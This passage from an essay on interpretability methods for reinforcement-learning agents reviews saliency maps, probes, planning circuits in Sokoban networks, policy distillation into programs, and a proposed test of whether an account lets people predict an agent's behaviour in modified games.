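In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If the agent recognised gaps, a gap should be salient wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the bricks didn't preserve the pattern either, whether or not the ball and paddle were mirrored too. Because the saliency depended on location, the map was poor evidence of aiming. The agent may still have been aiming at the gap, since the researchers compared saliency maps, not the agent's shots.

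In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game involves no chance, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its route it was. The researchers froze the display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or filled it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map had pointed to something that did affect play and that few people would have thought to test, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

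The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies became less salient with distance, with a correlation of −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.03, and none of the five correlations exceeded 0.07 in magnitude. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations.

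### Attention profiles that predicted a failure

A more systematic use of saliency has since done better. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and averaged the totals over 50 fixed screens. This gave them a profile of how a network divides its "attention" among objects, and they tracked that profile throughout training. They compared ten agents for each of four algorithms: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

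In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents came to give about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect. Scores in the ordinary game would not have revealed the weakness, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400.

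The PPO result agrees with the earlier test, in which red bricks didn't lower PPO's score. But the comparison covers only four algorithms in one game, and they fall into two clusters, so it can't show how reliable a profile is in less clear-cut cases. A profile also measures only how much the bricks affect the network's output, not what the agent uses them for. Beylier and colleagues say that attention profiles can't establish whether a policy uses a feature, and that behavioural tests have to accompany them.

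### Information that is present but unused

Another way to look inside is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the game from the activity of the network's artificial neurons. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information but may not use it.

In the five-column game, the ball and the opponent's paddle are always in the same column during training, so a probe trained on ordinary games can't distinguish information about one from information about the other. The researcher has to train the probe on modified games in which the columns differ. Even if that probe finds the ball's column every time, the agent may still follow the opponent's paddle, because information about the ball can enter the network with the picture and have no effect on later layers. To find out whether the agent uses the information, the researcher has to change it, for example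 by replacing the activity that stands for "ball in column 2" with that for "ball in column 4". If the agent's paddle then goes to column 4, the agent uses the information.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with behavioural tests in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect their own two sides. Beginners learn useful patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

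The researchers studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero agent, which chooses its moves with a network and a search. They trained probes on 2,500 boards for each concept. As a control, they trained other probes on the same boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. To test the useful patterns behaviourally, they built 100 boards per concept where the opponent attacks the pattern and the agent loses unless it replies correctly.

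By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and played in them in 25% of the tests. The agent may still recognise dead cells, since a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already decided.

The agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes could find most of the concepts in its network. The search apparently found the right replies first, and the network, which is trained to match the search, learned them later. For a while, the whole agent could use a pattern that its network hardly encoded. Behavioural tests can also detect this gap if researchers switch off the search, and the network's own moves did improve later than the search's. But only the probes could show where in the network the concepts were. Patterns that decide the game at once were clearest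 in the last layers, and patterns that matter later were clearest in the middle layers.

Neither method settled whether the network uses what the probes found. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern leads to misplaying it. They also point out that on every board with a useful pattern, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent might pass the tests by blocking such chains in general.

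### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have taken this further in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets among walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays Sokoban very well. The network has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move, but has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

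These agents behave as if they plan. They solve more levels, for instance, when they get extra time before the first move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can't settle the matter, because a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. They looked for a plan inside the network in three steps:

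1. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own movements. All did far better than probes that saw only the board.
2. They watched the plan develop. It grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and routes that ran into trouble gave way to others. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the plan became a better guide to what it did afterwards.
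3. They edited the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the network's activity so that it represented the long one.

After edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% after random edits of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%. Edits to the first layer redirected boxes less reliably, in 56.2% of levels. These results show that the agent uses the plan, which the theorems on world models do not establish.

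Looking inside an agent can also explain behaviour that seems like a mistake. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. The plan inside the network improves during those steps, and the researchers conclude that the agent circles to get more time to compute.

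A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), went beyond probes and examined all 96 channels of such a network. Each channel is a grid with one value per square of the board. The study found 59 channels that store planned routes, many of them for a single direction. Repeatedly erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

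Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different move by changing its plan. Edits to the channels for the agent's own route succeeded 53.2% of the time, while edits based on a probe succeeded only 20.7% of the time. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves well and still misidentify what produces them, much as the opponent's paddle in Pong predicts where the ball is.

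The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards. Because the researchers knew which of the network's weights extend a route from one square to the next, they could multiply those weights by 1.4 and get the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level. A behavioural test can show that an agent fails on large boards, but not which weights to change.

Sokoban is a favourable case for looking inside the agent because the network's grids line up with the squares of the board, yet 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other kind of network and one other game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

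These studies also depend on behavioural tests. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. Without that check, they would have shown that the network contains something that looks like a plan, but not that the agent follows it.

### Testing an agent's predictions

Some agents make predictions that people can read, so researchers can test both these predictions and the agent's moves. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) tested the predictions of an agent that plays a strategy game in which two players buy troops to attack each other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts the next two rounds and estimates its chance of winning.

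People write rules that describe impossible or inconsistent predictions. For example, a base can't regain health, so any predicted state in which it does is an error. Other rules use symmetry. If someone swaps the two lanes of the battlefield, the predictions should swap too. This is metamorphic testing applied to the agent's predictions. In a user study, AI researchers used this method to find previously unknown flaws.

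A flawed prediction matters only if it changes the agent's move, and the agent may choose the same purchase despite the flaw. Inspecting predictions also works only when people can understand the states an agent predicts, so Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero, which plans using its own encoding of states.

### The diversity hypothesis

If agents that generalise well also tended to have understandable networks, a behavioural test would be indirect evidence about what is inside. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed such a link in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features (things that part of the network detects, such as obstacles) tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. They trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of game levels and found that agents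 trained on more levels generalised better and had more interpretable features.

The phrase "at that level" matters because the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had met varied obstacles in training, but the coin was always in the same place. The hypothesis suggests that their networks should have clear features for obstacles but perhaps none that detect a coin regardless of its position. Their estimates of future reward hardly depended on whether a coin was visible, which fits the hypothesis. But the training reward is enough to explain this, since the agents never needed to look for the coin.

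The Sokoban networks also fit this pattern, since they were trained on a large and varied set of levels and researchers could label most of their channels. To test it properly, researchers would need to train the same architecture on only a few levels, then ask people to label channels from both networks without knowing which network each channel came from.

Even if the hypothesis is true, robustness need not indicate readable features. Diverse training might cause both, so an agent that became robust in another way might have no readable features. Object masks, for example, protect an agent from changes of colour without more diverse training. To test this, researchers could keep the training levels fixed, make some agents more robust by other means, and see whether their features become easier to interpret.

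### Readable policies and robust policies

Measuring readability is difficult because studies with people are expensive and their results depend on who takes part. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure it without human participants. They fit a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, a set of weighted sums or a very small network, to the choices of a trained network. In the better-performing versions, the simple policy plays the game and trains on the actions the original network would have chosen in each situation.

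They then write every policy out as a plain Python program that shows each calculation, and measure the time it takes to choose an action and its size in bytes. The time approximates the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size approximates the effort of reading the whole program. The two measures can differ, because a large decision tree takes a long time to read but uses only one path for each decision.

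One program plays MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. The program calculates a weighted sum of the car's position and speed for each of three actions and picks the action with the largest sum, which a person could do with a pocket calculator.

More readable policies did not always perform worse. In Pong, a decision tree gave the best combination of readability and performance, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. In LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, a small neural network did best. None of the simple policies solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 in Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity may also help a policy generalise, but they tested the policies only in the unmodified games.

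A readable policy can fail when the game changes. The decision tree that first exposed the Pong shortcut was easy to follow, but it failed when the opponent became invisible. Copying a network into a program may also add a shortcut that the network didn't use. If the network tracks the ball but the opponent's paddle is nearly always at the same height as the ball, a program that follows the paddle will match almost all the network's choices.

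Robust policies can also be uninterpretable. DRC agents could already handle different numbers of boxes in 2019, but studies didn't find plans inside them until 2024 and 2025. In the Atari tests, the IMPALA agents stayed above expert level on average, but their scores don't show how they did it. Researchers therefore have to measure robustness and interpretability separately.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

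This strengthens the objection that behavioural tests have nothing to do with interpretability. An agent can keep its score in 30 modified games without anyone understanding how it works.

The best reply is to test someone's account of the agent rather than the agent itself. One reason to understand an agent is to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. An account therefore counts at least partly as understanding if it lets a person predict the agent's behaviour in a modified game. The account can come from the network's weights, a decision tree or earlier behavioural tests. This standard is weaker than Lipton's simulatability because the person doesn't have to reproduce the network's calculations.

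"The agent puts its paddle level with the opponent's" is a good account by this standard, because it predicts that the agent will miss the ball when the opponent freezes and where its paddle will be. "The agent's score falls by 80% when the opponent freezes" is a poor one, because it doesn't predict what happens under any other modification. "The agent is robust" predicts a good score but none of the agent's moves. On this reply, then, robustness alone isn't interpretability, but behavioural tests can still contribute to it.

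*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how much an agent's internals help with prediction. A neural network was trained to predict an agent's next five actions in new Sokoban levels, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given just the current state and action, the network predicted a MuZero agent correctly 40% of the time. When also given the agent's plan, it was correct 87% of the time. For DRC and IMPALA agents, access to their hidden activity improved predictions only moderately.

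In that experiment, one network predicted another, so no person had to understand anything. Chung and colleagues also didn't change the game's rules or appearance. The result shows that plans help predict what an agent will do, but testing understanding would require people and modified games.

Such a test could use Pong. Each participant sees the screen at the moment the opponent hits the ball, and marks where the agent's paddle will be when the ball arrives. Some positions come from games with a frozen or invisible opponent, and others from games with harmless changes, so that participants can't do well by always predicting a miss. The researchers have to finalise the account before anyone chooses the modifications. Otherwise they could adjust it to fit the results.

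The predictions should be made by people who did not write the account. One group watches ordinary games. Another watches the same games and also reads the account. A third reads a false account of the same length, such as "the agent follows the ball but reacts late", in case reading any explanation makes people think harder. Everyone should have the same short time limit, and nobody should use a computer. Given unlimited time and the network's weights, a person could calculate every move without understanding the agent.

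Suppose that people who only watched the games predict 40% of the positions correctly, to within the height of a paddle, and people who read the account predict 85%. If perfect prediction is possible, the account has closed (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 75%, of the gap between the watchers' accuracy and perfect accuracy. If the agent acts partly at random, so that the best possible prediction is right only 95% of the time, the figure is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. The researchers should also report each modification separately, because an account may work well when the opponent freezes and fail when the ball changes colour.

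An account of an agent can predict its behaviour well and still leave some questions open. Using an account based only on the two paddles, researchers might predict every miss without knowing which weights to change, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues knew which ones to multiply. Two accounts may also give the same predictions in every modified game tried so far. To choose between them, researchers have to find a modification for which the predictions differ, or look inside the network for a difference between the accounts and edit it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
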